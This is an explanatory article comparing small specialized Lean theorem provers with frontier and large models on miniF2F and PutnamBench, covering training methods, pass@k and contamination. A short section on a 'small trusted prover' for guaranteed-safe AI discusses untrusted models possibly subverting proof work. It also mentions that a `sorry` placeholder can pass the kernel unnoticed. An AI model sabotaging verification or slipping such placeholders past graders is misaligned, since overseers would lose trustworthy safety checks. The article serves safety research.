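# Small specialized theorem provers compared with frontier general models in formal proving

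## Lean, prover models and the case for a small trusted prover

Formal theorem proving means writing mathematical proofs in a language so exact that a computer can check every step. Mathematicians use it to settle whether an argument is right, and engineers use it to prove that a program does what it should. The work is slow. In an MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) reports that published software projects often needed three to ten lines of proof for each line of code.

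Language models can now write such proofs. Some developers train small provers, models of up to about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) that learn to write formal proofs and little else. Mid-sized provers have about 32 billion parameters, and there are also large specialized systems, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which worked on the non-geometry problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Other developers use general models, which are trained for many tasks. The most capable general models at any given time are called frontier models. How closely small provers can match frontier models matters to anyone with a limited budget, and to some AI safety researchers, who hope that a weak model they trust could write proofs about systems they don't trust.

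### A theorem in Lean

Most of these models write in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant now in its fourth version. Leonardo de Moura started the project at Microsoft Research in 2013. According to Lean's reference manual, the project aims to combine a small, trustworthy proof checker with convenient automation. Lean users share Mathlib, a library of definitions and, by Tan's account, hundreds of thousands of proved theorems.

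Problem B1 of the 1988 Putnam competition, a contest for North American undergraduates, makes a short example. It asks for a proof that any product *ab* of two integers, each at least 2, equals *xy + xz + yz* + 1 for some positive integers *x*, *y* and *z*. Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *PutnamBench*, state and prove it in Lean. Lightly rewritten, their version runs:

```
theorem putnam_1988_b1 :
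    ∀ a b : ℤ, 2 ≤ a → 2 ≤ b →
      ∃ x y z : ℤ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 0 < z ∧
        x * y + x * z + y * z + 1 = a * b := by
  intro a b ha hb
  use a - 1, b - 1, 1
  refine ⟨by linarith, by linarith, by linarith, ?_⟩
  ring
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement, and the rest is the proof. Each line of the proof is a tactic, a command that changes what remains to prove. Lean maintains a proof state, which lists the open goals and the facts available for proving them.

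The first tactic, `intro`, introduces an arbitrary *a* and *b* and names the two hypotheses that they are at least 2. Then `use` sets *x* to *a* − 1, *y* to *b* − 1 and *z* to 1. It remains to prove that each of these three values is positive and that the equation holds. The `refine` line splits this into four claims, proves the first three with `linarith`, a tactic for linear arithmetic, and leaves the equation open. Finally, `ring` proves the equation by multiplying out (*a* − 1)(*b* − 1) + (*a* − 1) + (*b* − 1) + 1 to get *ab*.

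The only inventive step is choosing the three values in the `use` line, and the automation does the rest. GPT-4 found the original proof, with the same three values, on the first of ten attempts (the benchmark's homepage credits GPT-4o). This is a modest achievement, since the problem is one of the easiest in the competition's history, but the division of labour between model and automation is typical.

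### From text to an accepted proof

A model produces only text. It receives the statement, perhaps with a few examples, and writes a continuation one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The text may be a proof or only resemble one.

Lean then processes it in stages, described in Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation*. A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree. Elaboration then translates the tree into a much simpler core language and fills in whatever the writer left out. For instance, the theorem above doesn't specify what kind of number each 2 is, so the elaborator infers that it is an integer. Elaboration also runs the tactics. `linarith` is a program that builds a piece of a proof in the core language. Finally, the kernel, the small part of Lean that determines whether a finished proof is valid, checks the result against the rules of the logic.

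If the model had written `use a, b, 1`, the three positivity claims would still be proved, but `ring` would have to prove *ab* + *a* + *b* + 1 = *ab*, which is false for positive *a* and *b*. Lean would report an error and show the unproved goal, and no proof would reach the kernel. A faulty tactic might build a piece of core-language proof that breaks the rules, but the kernel would catch it. So a user doesn't need to trust the tactics or the model, but does need to trust the kernel, which is why its developers keep it small. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing your own kernel, describes the task as too long for an afternoon but within reach of amateurs, and independent versions already exist.

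Lean also has a placeholder for a missing proof, `sorry`. People often use it to sketch an argument first and fill the gaps later. Lean treats it as an axiom that can prove anything, so the kernel accepts a file containing `sorry` even though the file hasn't proved what it seems to prove. A command that lists the axioms behind a theorem shows whether its proof relies on `sorry`, and anyone who grades a model's proofs automatically has to run this check or an equivalent one.

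A harder limit is that the kernel cannot check whether the formal statement is the one somebody meant. Its acceptance means only that the statement follows from the definitions and axioms in force. If whoever formalized Putnam 1988 B1 had forgotten the three positivity conditions, the values *ab* − 1, 1 and 0 would satisfy the equation, and the kernel would correctly accept a proof of a trivial theorem.

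The Lean reference manual treats unreviewed AI proofs as potentially malicious. It recommends that a person write the theorem statement in a separate trusted file, and that a tool build the proof in isolation and confirm that it proves exactly that statement. Rute (2025) had described the same arrangement on the Lean community's forum, with one party writing the theorem with a `sorry` in place of the proof and an untrusted agent supplying the proof.

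### Whole proofs, single steps and tools

The simplest way to use a prover is whole-proof generation. The model writes a complete proof in one go, Lean checks it, and the model starts over if the proof fails. Developers can repeat this many times. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), lists 25,600 attempts per problem for Goedel-Prover-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2025.

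In step-by-step search, an older method, the model receives the current proof state and proposes a single tactic, Lean runs it, and the new state goes back to the model. If the model proposes several tactics for each state, the possible proofs form a tree, and a search program chooses which branch to extend. An early OpenAI prover worked this way. Its developers found the task harder than games like chess in one respect, because the number of possible moves is infinite. A tactic such as `use`, for example, can take any mathematical expression as its argument. A language model helps because it can generate plausible expressions. The developers also trained the prover on each new proof it found, so that after eight rounds it could prove theorems it couldn't prove at the start.

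Strong tactics reduce the work a model must do to find a proof. Zheng, Han and Polu (2021), in *MiniF2F*, give the example of proving *ab* ≤ 1 from *a*² + *b*² = 2. In Lean, their 700-million-parameter model, GPT-f, proved it in one line by calling a tactic for nonlinear arithmetic with three hints, that *a*², *b*² and (*a* − *b*)² are never negative. The tactic failed without hints. GPT-f found no proof in Metamath, a proof language that lacks tactics this strong, because it would have had to write out a very large number of elementary steps. Part of a small prover's apparent ability therefore comes from Lean's automation, which general models also use.

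In the newest approach, the model can use tools to run Lean on a draft and read the error messages, search Mathlib for a useful theorem, set aside the pieces that already check, or break the theorem into smaller ones. The program that provides these tools is called a scaffold. Its simplest use is self-correction, in which the model revises a failed proof after reading the error messages. Jiang and colleagues point out that the standard for a proof stays the same, because the same kernel checks the final text. The tools also allow systems without specialized training to compete. Numina-Lean-Agent, one of the systems in their survey, connects a general-purpose coding agent to Lean and to search tools, with no training specifically for formal proof.

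### Counting successes: pass@k

A model samples its text partly at random, so it may prove a theorem on one attempt and fail on the next. Developers therefore report pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is a valid proof. The obvious way to measure it is to make *k* attempts at each problem and count, but the result then varies a good deal from run to run. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, proposed a steadier method, which provers have since taken over from programming. Make *n* attempts at a problem, with *n* at least as large as *k*, count the *c* successes, and compute

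$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator counts the ways to pick *k* of the *n* attempts, and the numerator counts the ways to pick *k* attempts that all failed. Their ratio is the probability that *k* randomly chosen attempts include no success, so one minus the ratio is the probability that they include at least one. The benchmark score is the average of this last probability over all problems.

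If a model makes 10 attempts at a theorem and succeeds in 2, and *k* is 3, there are 120 ways to choose 3 of the 10 attempts and 56 ways to choose 3 of the 8 failures. The estimated chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is therefore 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. Chen and colleagues show that a simpler formula, which gives each attempt a 0.2 chance of success and yields 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, is too low on average. It in effect samples the attempts with replacement, so it can draw the same failure twice.

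A model's pass@*k* score depends heavily on *k*. Chen and colleagues' programming model, Codex, solved 28.8% of their test problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. They also describe pass@*k* as the score of a model whose best answer is picked by an oracle. Everyday programming has no such oracle, but in Lean the kernel serves as one. It can check a thousand attempts and keep the single valid proof, so nobody has to read the rest. A small prover can therefore be useful even if nearly all its attempts fail, as long as each attempt takes little compute and one succeeds.

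*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the formula assumes independent attempts. Self-correction breaks this assumption because the second attempt depends on the errors in the first. Tree search creates a different problem because one "attempt" may contain a whole search. COPRA, a system built on GPT-4 Turbo, could query its model up to 100 times within a single attempt, but the tables still list its result as one attempt. Two scores with the same *k* can therefore reflect very different amounts of computation, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that search budgets generally do not convert into a common pass@*k*.

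### The two standard problem sets

Many published comparisons use one of two collections of problems. One is miniF2F, which contains 488 statements from school and olympiad mathematics. Zheng and colleagues split them evenly into a validation set, for use during development, and a test set. Each set has 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, 60 from the American contests AMC and AIME, 130 from MATH (a collection of exercises graded by difficulty) and 34 that they added themselves. Algebra, number theory and inequalities dominate because geometry and combinatorics were hard to express in the proof languages of the time. When the original problem requires finding an answer, the formal version usually supplies it and requires only the proof, which can be much easier. The collection predates Lean 4, and volunteers later ported it to that version.

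PutnamBench takes its problems from the Putnam competition, so it includes undergraduate analysis, linear algebra and abstract algebra. Its UT Austin homepage lists 672 problems in Lean 4. Tsoukalas and colleagues started with 640, and *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (2025) tested on 644 and noted a later extension to 658, so older results are out of fewer problems. About 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. PutnamBench stores the answer separately from the theorem, so a tester can either give it to the model or require the model to find it. Only the first task resembles miniF2F.

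### Four meanings of "small"

People usually call a model small based on its total number of parameters, which determines how much memory it needs and so whether it runs on a single graphics card or a rack of them. Among the systems in Jiang and colleagues' survey, the total ranges from 299 million for ReProver, a step-by-step prover, to 671 billion for DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

A model's active parameters are the ones it uses to process a given token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a routing mechanism sends each token through only some of the network's blocks, so a model might store 120 billion parameters but use only 6 billion for each token. Such a model needs as much memory as a large one, but its compute per token is closer to that of a small one. Whether it counts as small depends on whether the user cares about memory or compute.

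Compute per problem depends on the number of attempts as well as the size of the model. The computation for each token grows roughly in proportion to the active parameters, so a 7-billion-parameter model that makes 25,600 attempts does about as much computation as a 700-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters and makes 256 attempts of the same length. A comparison that reports model sizes but not the number of attempts may mislead readers about which system uses less compute.

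Models also differ in breadth of training, which doesn't depend on their size. A model trained mostly on Lean code and mathematics is narrow even if it has many parameters. It is hard to say how narrow a prover is, though, because many start from a general model and specialize later, and some learn by distillation, which means training on the outputs of a stronger, broadly trained model.

The systems researchers compare differ on all four counts, often at once. AlphaProof is narrow but uses a great deal of compute, and Leanstral 1.5, a prover with few active parameters, can work on a problem for a very long time. If readers are told only that a small model beat a large one, they can't tell which of these quantities was small.

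### The idea of a small trusted prover

Guaranteed-safe AI is a research programme that would replace or at least supplement testing with proof. It has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings; a specification, which states what the system must and must not bring about; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification under that model. For a system of realistic size, verification involves many proof obligations, which are statements that must each be proved before the whole proof is complete. Tan, whose supervisor Max Tegmark is a prominent advocate of provable safety, distinguishes two bottlenecks in this work. The first is writing the specification, where a subtle mistake can make the proof worthless because a system can meet the flawed specification and still contain the bug. The second is finding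 the proofs.

The small prover is a proposal for addressing the second bottleneck. The most capable models are also the ones whose intentions are hardest to vouch for, so it would be better not to rely on them for proofs about their own safety. Perhaps a trusted model could write the proofs instead, meaning one that its users judge unlikely to subvert the work, based on its limited capability or on testing. Lean's kernel checks each proof, so the proof's validity doesn't depend on trust in its author. Trust still matters because Lean's tactics can run arbitrary code on the machine that checks them, and because a model that writes proofs may end up writing definitions and specifications too. The kernel can't find a proof that the model failed to find, so the proposal works only if a model weak enough to trust can still prove what safety work requires.

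## Goedel-Prover-V2: an 8-billion-parameter model against a 671-billion one

*Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, August 2025) provides the main evidence that a small prover can keep up with a far larger one. It reports that its 8-billion-parameter model proved more of miniF2F's test problems than DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which has 671 billion parameters. Both models are specialized provers, so the result compares sizes and doesn't show how a specialist fares against a general model.

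### How DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned to plan

In early 2025, general models could often plan a proof in ordinary mathematical language but struggled to write a complete one in Lean. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, therefore asked a general model, DeepSeek-V3, only for a sketch. It reasoned about the theorem in words, broke the argument into subgoals, and stated each subgoal in Lean with `sorry` in place of its proof. For a very easy theorem, a sketch of this kind might read:

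```
theorem sketch (x : ℝ) : 0 < x^2 - 2*x + 3 := by
  have h1 : x^2 - 2*x + 3 = (x - 1)^2 + 2 := by sorry
  have h2 : 0 ≤ (x - 1)^2 := by sorry
  linarith
```

A 7-billion-parameter prover then worked on the subgoals one at a time, and for each it could assume the earlier ones. Once it had proved them all, their proofs combined to form a proof of the original theorem.

The most useful cases were theorems that the 7B prover couldn't prove in one go but whose subgoals it could all prove. Ren and colleagues collected hundreds of these and joined each assembled proof to DeepSeek-V3's reasoning about it. These examples, along with simpler proofs from earlier rounds of training, were the initial training data for the 671B model, which they built on the base version of DeepSeek-V3.

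In the reinforcement learning that followed, the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 theorems per round. A proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if not, and training made the model more likely to write proofs like those that scored higher than others for the same theorem. Early on, a second reward penalized proofs that left out the planned subgoals. Ren and colleagues then trained a new 7B model on the large model's outputs and gave it the same reinforcement learning.

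The original pairing of DeepSeek-V3's sketches with the 7B prover already solved 90.2% of miniF2F's validation set, compared with 91.0% for the finished 671B model. The problems in that set were part of the training.

### Two generations of Goedel-Prover

The first Goedel-Prover addressed a different problem, the shortage of human-written formal statements for provers to practise on. In *Goedel-Prover*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) produced more through autoformalization, the machine translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language. They trained two translators with different styles and kept the translations that Lean accepted and a general model judged faithful, which gave them 1.64 million statements.

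They then used expert iteration, training the prover on its own new proofs as OpenAI had done with its early prover. In each round, the prover attempted every statement 16 times. After eight rounds, they had proofs for over 800,000 statements. The resulting 7B model scored 57.6% on miniF2F at pass@32 and solved 7 PutnamBench problems at pass@512. They originally counted eight, but dropped one after finding, in discussion with PutnamBench's developers, that its formal statement was wrong.

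Bad statements were a problem in training too. People examined a sample of the statements that no prover had proved and found that more than 80% were mistranslated. The second version therefore started with a better translator, whose translations passed for 228 of 300 competition problems, compared with 161 for the translator built for Kimina-Prover, a rival described below.

Lin and colleagues built the new provers on two general models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and first trained them on proofs generated by DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Their method has four other distinctive features.

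Goedel-Prover-V2 generates problems of graded difficulty through a method called scaffolded data synthesis ("scaffold" here does not mean the software that gives a model its tools). One approach starts from a failed proof, which may still contain sensible subgoals. A Lean tactic extracts the unproved subgoals as new, easier theorems. Some of these are false, so the training set also includes their negations. The other approach uses a general model, Qwen3-32B, to write easier relatives of problems the prover failed and harder variants of those it solved. For instance, a problem about positive numbers with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1 becomes harder if the condition is written as *xy* + *yz* + *zx* = *xyz*, which is the same condition on 1/*x*, 1/*y* and 1/*z*. The translator puts the new problems into Lean, and general models filter out unfaithful translations and trivial problems.

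The provers also learned self-correction. In the main tests they could revise a failed proof twice per attempt.

During reinforcement learning, the model attempted a new proof for half the inputs and a first correction for the other half. Training used only theorems that the model proved at least once but in no more than 75% of its attempts. If all attempts at a theorem fail or all succeed, there is no better attempt to learn from.

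The last ingredient repairs a side effect of training. As training went on, the model succeeded more often on a single attempt, but its attempts became more alike, so its score over 32 attempts fell. Lin and colleagues countered this by averaging the parameters from before training, θ₀, with those from after it, θ:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

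They averaged after supervised training and again after reinforcement learning.

### What each step adds

Ablations, which remove or vary one ingredient at a time, cover three of the four ingredients. When Lin and colleagues withheld the error messages and showed the model only its failed attempt, self-correction helped markedly less. Withholding the model's earlier reasoning hurt performance slightly. With the error messages, up to five revisions and room for longer texts, the 32B model reached 92.7% on miniF2F with 32 attempts, compared with 92.2% with 8,192 attempts and no revision.

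Longer reinforcement learning steadily raised the single-attempt score, but it raised the score over many attempts only when the model could correct itself. As the model-averaging coefficient α increased from a low value, the score over many attempts rose and then fell.

No ablation isolates the effect of the graded problems, so their contribution is unknown. It can't be inferred from the large improvement over the first Goedel-Prover, because Goedel-Prover-V2 also has a different base model, better translations and stronger proofs to learn from.

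### A narrow lead on miniF2F

Both groups tested on Lean 4.9 and on nearly the same corrected version of miniF2F. The scores on its test set were:

| Model | 32 attempts | 1,024 attempts | 8,192 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7B | 75.6% | 79.9% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671B | 82.4% | 86.6% | 88.9% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 8B | 84.6% | 87.9% | 90.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 8B, with self-correction | 86.7% | 89.3% | – |
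| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | 88.1% | 91.8% | 92.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B, with self-correction | 90.4% | 92.6% | – |

The 8B model solves about five more of the 244 problems than the 671B model at 32 attempts, and three more at 8,192. A later result gives reason for caution about a lead this small. In *Compile to Compress*, Li, Tian and Wang (2026) ran the 32B Goedel model themselves with 64 attempts per problem and got 84.4%, where Lin and colleagues had reported 89.8%. That difference is more than twice the 8B model's lead at 32 attempts. Li, Tian and Wang don't explain it, but they used Lean 4.15, and a prover trained on one version of Lean and Mathlib may write commands that another version rejects. It is safer to call the 8B and 671B models roughly equal on this set than to call the smaller one better.

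The rows with self-correction also need careful reading, because an attempt with two revisions can contain three proofs, so 32 attempts can produce 96. Without self-correction, the 8B model scored 86.1% on miniF2F with 64 attempts and 86.5% with 128, so two rounds of correction raised its score little more than the same number of fresh proofs would have. Correction may still take less compute than fresh proofs, since Lin and colleagues capped an attempt with corrections at 40,000 tokens and a plain one at 30,000.

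Lin and colleagues describe their 8B model as nearly 80 times smaller than the 671B model, which is true of total parameters. But the larger model is based on DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters, according to its technical report. It therefore uses less than five times as much compute per token as the 8B model.

### What was known about general models

In a separate test from April 2025, *Kimina-Prover Preview* compared specialists with general models. The Numina and Kimi teams used reinforcement learning to train a 72B prover to reason in a mixture of words and Lean fragments. To keep the reasoning tied to the proof, they discarded outputs whose fragments covered less than 60% of the final code. They then distilled the 72B model into 7B and 1.5B versions.

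With 32 independent attempts at each miniF2F problem, the three models scored 68.9%, 63.1% and 56.2%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.7% and OpenAI's o3-mini 24.6%, so even the smallest specialist was well ahead of both. According to the Kimina team, both general models could solve all 15 of the set's AIME problems in ordinary language, but Gemini proved only two of them in Lean and o3-mini only one.

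This lead depended on how the general models were used. Jiang and colleagues record that by July 2025 a scaffold called Delta-Prover had brought Gemini 2.5 Pro to 95.9%, with a budget of 16,384 attempts.

### PutnamBench and the limits of near-parity

On undergraduate competition problems, all these provers did far worse. Lin and colleagues published PutnamBench results for their 32B model but not for the 8B one, so the headline comparison has no counterpart there. The available results are:

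| Model | Attempts per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B, with self-correction | 184 | 86 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B, with self-correction | 32 | 57 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | 32 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671B | 1,024 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671B | 32 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7B | 1,024 | 11 |
| Kimina-Prover, distilled 7B | 192 | 10 |
| First Goedel-Prover, 7B | 512 | 7 |

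The benchmark had about 650 problems at the time, so the best score is 13% and the 7B models are all below 2%. (Ren and colleagues claim 49 problems for their 671B model, two more than Lin and colleagues credit it with.)

The small models came close on miniF2F but were far behind on the other set partly because most of miniF2F is easy for any good prover, so large differences in ability can show up only on the remaining problems. The 671B model solved 128 of the test set's 130 MATH exercises but only 10 of its 20 olympiad problems. Li and colleagues found that the 32B Goedel model solved 74% of the test set within four attempts, and an 8B version of Kimina-Prover solved 68%.

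Some of the harder problems in miniF2F are also easier than the olympiad problems they are named after. Problem 6 of the 1981 International Mathematical Olympiad defines a function *f* by three rules and requires solvers to find *f*(4, 1981), a tower of powers of 2 with 3 subtracted. Lin and colleagues point out that miniF2F requires only a proof of an intermediate step, *f*(4, *y* + 1) = 2^(*f*(4, *y*) + 3) − 3. For Problem 6 of 1983, the formal version requires a proof of the inequality but omits the question of when equality holds. Lin and colleagues assembled MathOlympiadBench, a set of 360 olympiad-level problems with checked statements. In Li and colleagues' runs with 64 attempts, the 32B Goedel model solved 84% of miniF2F and 15% of MathOlympiadBench.

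The length of the proofs matters as well. Suppose, as a simplification, that one prover gets each step right 95% of the time and another 90%, and that the steps are independent. On a proof of three steps, both are almost certain to succeed within 32 attempts. On a proof of 100 steps, the first has a 99.8% chance of succeeding within 1,024 attempts and the second less than 3%. Extra attempts can therefore make up for a small difference in reliability on short proofs, but not on long ones.

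The two DeepSeek models fit this pattern. At 1,024 attempts, the 7B model is within seven points of the 671B model on miniF2F but solves less than a quarter as many problems on PutnamBench. Increasing the attempts from 32 to 1,024 more than doubled the large model's PutnamBench score, while the small model's rose only from 9 problems to 11. Because the 7B model learned partly from the larger one's outputs, this comparison tests the effect of size better than one between models from different developers, and it clearly favours the large model.

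In one odd exception, the 7B model outperformed the 671B model. When Ren and colleagues had both write proofs without reasoning first, the 7B model solved 23 PutnamBench problems and the 671B model solved 16. By their count, the small model solved 13 problems that the large one never did, and it frequently used the same two items from Mathlib's theory of cardinal numbers. They describe this as a skill discovered during reinforcement learning. But because so many of these surprising proofs rely on the same two items, someone should recheck them on another version of Lean before drawing conclusions about small models.

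### Getting more from the error messages

Li and colleagues improved existing provers by changing how they used failed attempts. They noticed that widely varied failed proofs produce only a few kinds of error. For the 8B Kimina-Prover on miniF2F, three messages made up just over half of all errors: `linarith` failed, a name was unknown, or goals remained unproved. A repair that a model learns on one theorem might therefore work on many others.

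The training examples came from each prover's own work and paired a failed proof with a valid proof of the same theorem. Lean's error messages were inserted into the failed proof at the lines where the errors occurred, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general model, wrote an explanation leading from one proof to the other. When revising, the prover saw only its latest failed proof, so its input didn't grow with every revision. The prover then went through expert iteration, repairing its own failed proofs and training on the repairs that worked.

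The improved prover builds a tree of proof attempts. At each step it either starts a new proof or repairs an earlier failure. If it chooses at random among the original theorem and all failures so far, it starts on average only 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n* new proofs in *n* attempts, or about six in 256, and the rest are repairs. Li and colleagues trained a second model to estimate which failures are worth repairing. On one Putnam problem, using this model cut the search from 45 attempts to 5.

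With 256 attempts on 660 PutnamBench problems, the 32B Goedel model went from solving 41 to solving 110, and the 8B Kimina-Prover from 10 to 25. The researchers did not test Goedel's 8B model. The same 32B Goedel model solved only 44 when trained on complete proofs without repairs, so the gain doesn't come simply from more training on proofs in the researchers' version of Lean. The new score also beats the 86 that Lin and colleagues got from 184 attempts with self-correction, which could have produced up to 552 proofs. On PutnamBench, a version that chose its repairs at random wrote about half as many tokens as the original prover but read over nine times as many.

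Most of the improvement seems to come from expert iteration rather than from Claude's explanations. With 64 attempts, the original Goedel model solved 32 Putnam problems by writing fresh proofs and 46 when it could repair failed ones in a random tree. Training on the examples with Claude's explanations raised the total to 47, and expert iteration raised it to 63.

MiniF2F scores rose much less, from 84.4% to 86.9% for the 32B model with 64 attempts. Li and colleagues' explanation is that spending attempts on repairs helps only if a repair is more likely to succeed than a fresh proof. On easy theorems a fresh proof usually works, so repairs add little. On the 38 test problems that the original model hadn't solved in 64 attempts, the share solved rose from 11% with fresh proofs to 26% with the guided tree.

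Even on those hard problems, few individual repairs succeeded. The Goedel model fixed about 4% of errors in which Lean failed to infer a missing piece of the code, but fewer than 0.1% of `linarith` failures. A `linarith` failure often means that the claim is false or that the proof lacks an idea, and the error message doesn't supply the missing idea. The best 8B prover in their comparison solved only 25 of the 660 PutnamBench problems, while much larger systems on the same leaderboard had solved more than 600.

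## Pythagoras-Prover: what small provers learn from larger models

Goedel-Prover-V2 was trained on proofs written by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 671-billion-parameter model whose performance on miniF2F it later matched. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026), by researchers at Imperial College London, Edinburgh and elsewhere, describes two provers, with 4 and 32 billion parameters, that were trained on proofs written by Goedel-Prover-V2. In this kind of distillation, the model that supplies the examples is called the teacher, and the model trained on them is called the student. Tracing each student back to its teacher shows how much of a small prover's ability comes from larger models.

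### Building the training set

Leang and colleagues started with mathematics problems in ordinary language from three public collections. Goedel-Prover-V2's companion translator turned each problem into a Lean statement. To catch mistranslations, they translated each statement back into ordinary language and discarded it if it no longer matched the original problem. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B then made two attempts at a proof, and the statement entered the training set only if Lean accepted at least one. Of 852,641 statements, 239,824 (28%) passed.

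The team also used failed proofs to create training problems. It sorted Lean's error messages into seven kinds, such as an algebra tactic that fails or a theorem name that doesn't exist. Two general models, Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B, received the failed proofs with their error messages and wrote simpler problems around the step that had gone wrong. If a proof failed at one inequality, for instance, the new problem might ask only for that inequality. Lean accepted proofs for 79% of the 331,069 simplified problems, and these proved problems became the easy tier of the training set. The statements proved in the first pass became the medium tier. One easy problem gives a rectangle with sides *a* and *a* + 9 and area 360, and asks for a proof that its perimeter is 78.

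For the hard tier, another general model, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote variants of competition problems, and Lean accepted proofs for about a quarter of them. The team kept the original competition problems for reinforcement learning. Altogether, the team had just over 800,000 statements with checked proofs.

### From checked proofs to unchecked ones

Leang and colleagues built the provers on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B and trained them on the easy tier first, then the medium, then the hard. To save computation, they limited each example to 8,192 tokens. If the teacher's reasoning and proof together exceeded this limit, they dropped the reasoning and kept the proof. If the proof alone was too long, they dropped the example, so the students saw no very long proofs at this stage.

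The reinforcement learning that followed resembled Goedel-Prover-V2's. The prover made eight attempts at each problem, and training used only problems that it solved between one and five times. Leang and colleagues call the gains modest and give no separate figure for them. They take this as a sign that the checked proofs had already taught the model most of what it could learn this way. Their other explanation is that a yes-or-no reward does little to teach the model the many different valid proofs a theorem can have.

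The last stage uses a method called Augmented Lean Formalisation (ALF). Qwen3.6-27B rewrote each training statement in five ways: a simpler version, a more general one, a useful lemma, a single step of the proof and a reformulation. The 4B and 32B provers each wrote one proof for every new statement and trained on their own proofs. The team checked that each output contained the intended statement but didn't verify the proofs in Lean, because checking millions of them would have taken too much computation. In a random sample of 2,000 that the team did check in Lean, 87.8% passed. The final training set had about 2 million examples, so if the sample is representative, roughly 200,000 or more were faulty.

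### A student that outperforms its teacher

With 32 attempts per problem, the 4B model solved 86.1% of miniF2F's test set, compared with 82.4% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 671B model. The difference is nine problems, and Leang and colleagues took the larger model's score from its developers' paper, so the caution about Goedel's 8B model also applies here. Pythagoras-Prover's 32B model solved 89.8% with 32 attempts and 93.0% with 2,048.

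The comparison with Goedel-Prover-V2 is better controlled because the Pythagoras-Prover team reran those models. Pythagoras-Prover's 32B model solved eight problems that its teacher, a model of the same size, had missed, and missed only one that the teacher had solved. The 4B model solved every problem that Goedel's 8B model had solved, plus seven more. A student can overtake its teacher partly because it learns only from the teacher's proofs that Lean accepts, then practises on problems of its own.

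On PutnamBench, the 32B model solved 48 of 672 problems with 32 attempts and 93 with 2,048. When it could correct its proofs, Goedel's 32B model had solved 57 with 32 attempts and 86 with 184. Leang and colleagues argue that fresh attempts take less compute than corrections, since a model making corrections has to reread its earlier work. They estimate compute by counting the pairs of tokens the network must compare. By that measure, 1,024 fresh attempts, which solve 88 problems, take about 5% less compute than Goedel's 184 attempts with corrections. But their token counts imply that the fresh attempts generate over 60% more text, so the ranking depends on how one measures compute. As with Goedel-Prover-V2, the published PutnamBench results cover only the 32B model.

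The team also used the same data to train a 4B diffusion model, which fills in missing tactics in blocks instead of writing one token at a time. It generated text 2.6 times as fast as the ordinary 4B model but solved much less of miniF2F (63.3%). Part of the gap comes from training on short texts. Pythagoras-LM's *Pythagoras-Prover*, the team's project page, reports that the ordinary model fell to 74.6% under a similar length limit.

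### Rewording the test

MiniF2F's problems have circulated for years, so a model may have been trained on some of them or their solutions, which researchers call contamination. Leang and colleagues searched their training data for overlaps with the benchmarks, from identical wording to near-identical sequences of tactics, and removed what they found. They couldn't do the same for all the data used to train Qwen3 and the earlier provers.

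They therefore also changed the test. GPT-5.5 wrote five variants of each of the 244 problems, with renamed variables, different numbers or a different form, and the team kept the two that differed most from the original. The resulting set, MiniF2F-ALF, has 488 statements. The scores below are all for 32 attempts and come from the project's model card, Pythagoras-LM's *Pythagoras-Prover-32B*. The last column is the difference between the other two.

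| Model | MiniF2F | MiniF2F-ALF | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671B | 82.4% | 79.7% | 2.7 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 8B | 84.6% | 82.6% | 2.0 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | 88.1% | 83.6% | 4.5 |
| Pythagoras-Prover, 4B | 86.1% | 83.2% | 2.9 |
| Pythagoras-Prover, 32B | 89.8% | 85.0% | 4.7 |

The project page's claim that Pythagoras-Prover "retains the most" accuracy is true of the final scores, but the 32B model also lost more points than any other model. This is surprising because Pythagoras-Prover had trained on variants made by the same method, which Leang and colleagues expected to protect it.

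The losses for the other provers are also uncertain, because their developers reported the scores on the original problems, while Leang and colleagues measured the scores on the variants. The head-to-head counts from the team's own reruns imply that Goedel's 8B model solved 203 of the original problems (83.2%) and its 32B model solved 212 (86.9%), which would make their losses only 0.6 and 3.3 points.

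A lower score on the variants would suggest memorization only if the variants were all true and no harder than the originals, and neither is certain. Some variants generalize the original theorem, which can make it harder to prove. The team used Lean and a Claude model to confirm that every statement was well formed, but a well-formed statement can still be false.

The two Goedel and two Pythagoras models all failed on the same 22 of the 244 original problems. If the 488 variants were equally hard, we would expect all four models to fail on about 44 of them, but all four failed on 68. The extra 24 are enough to cover the largest drop in the table, which amounts to 23 statements, so harder or false variants could explain the whole drop without any contamination.

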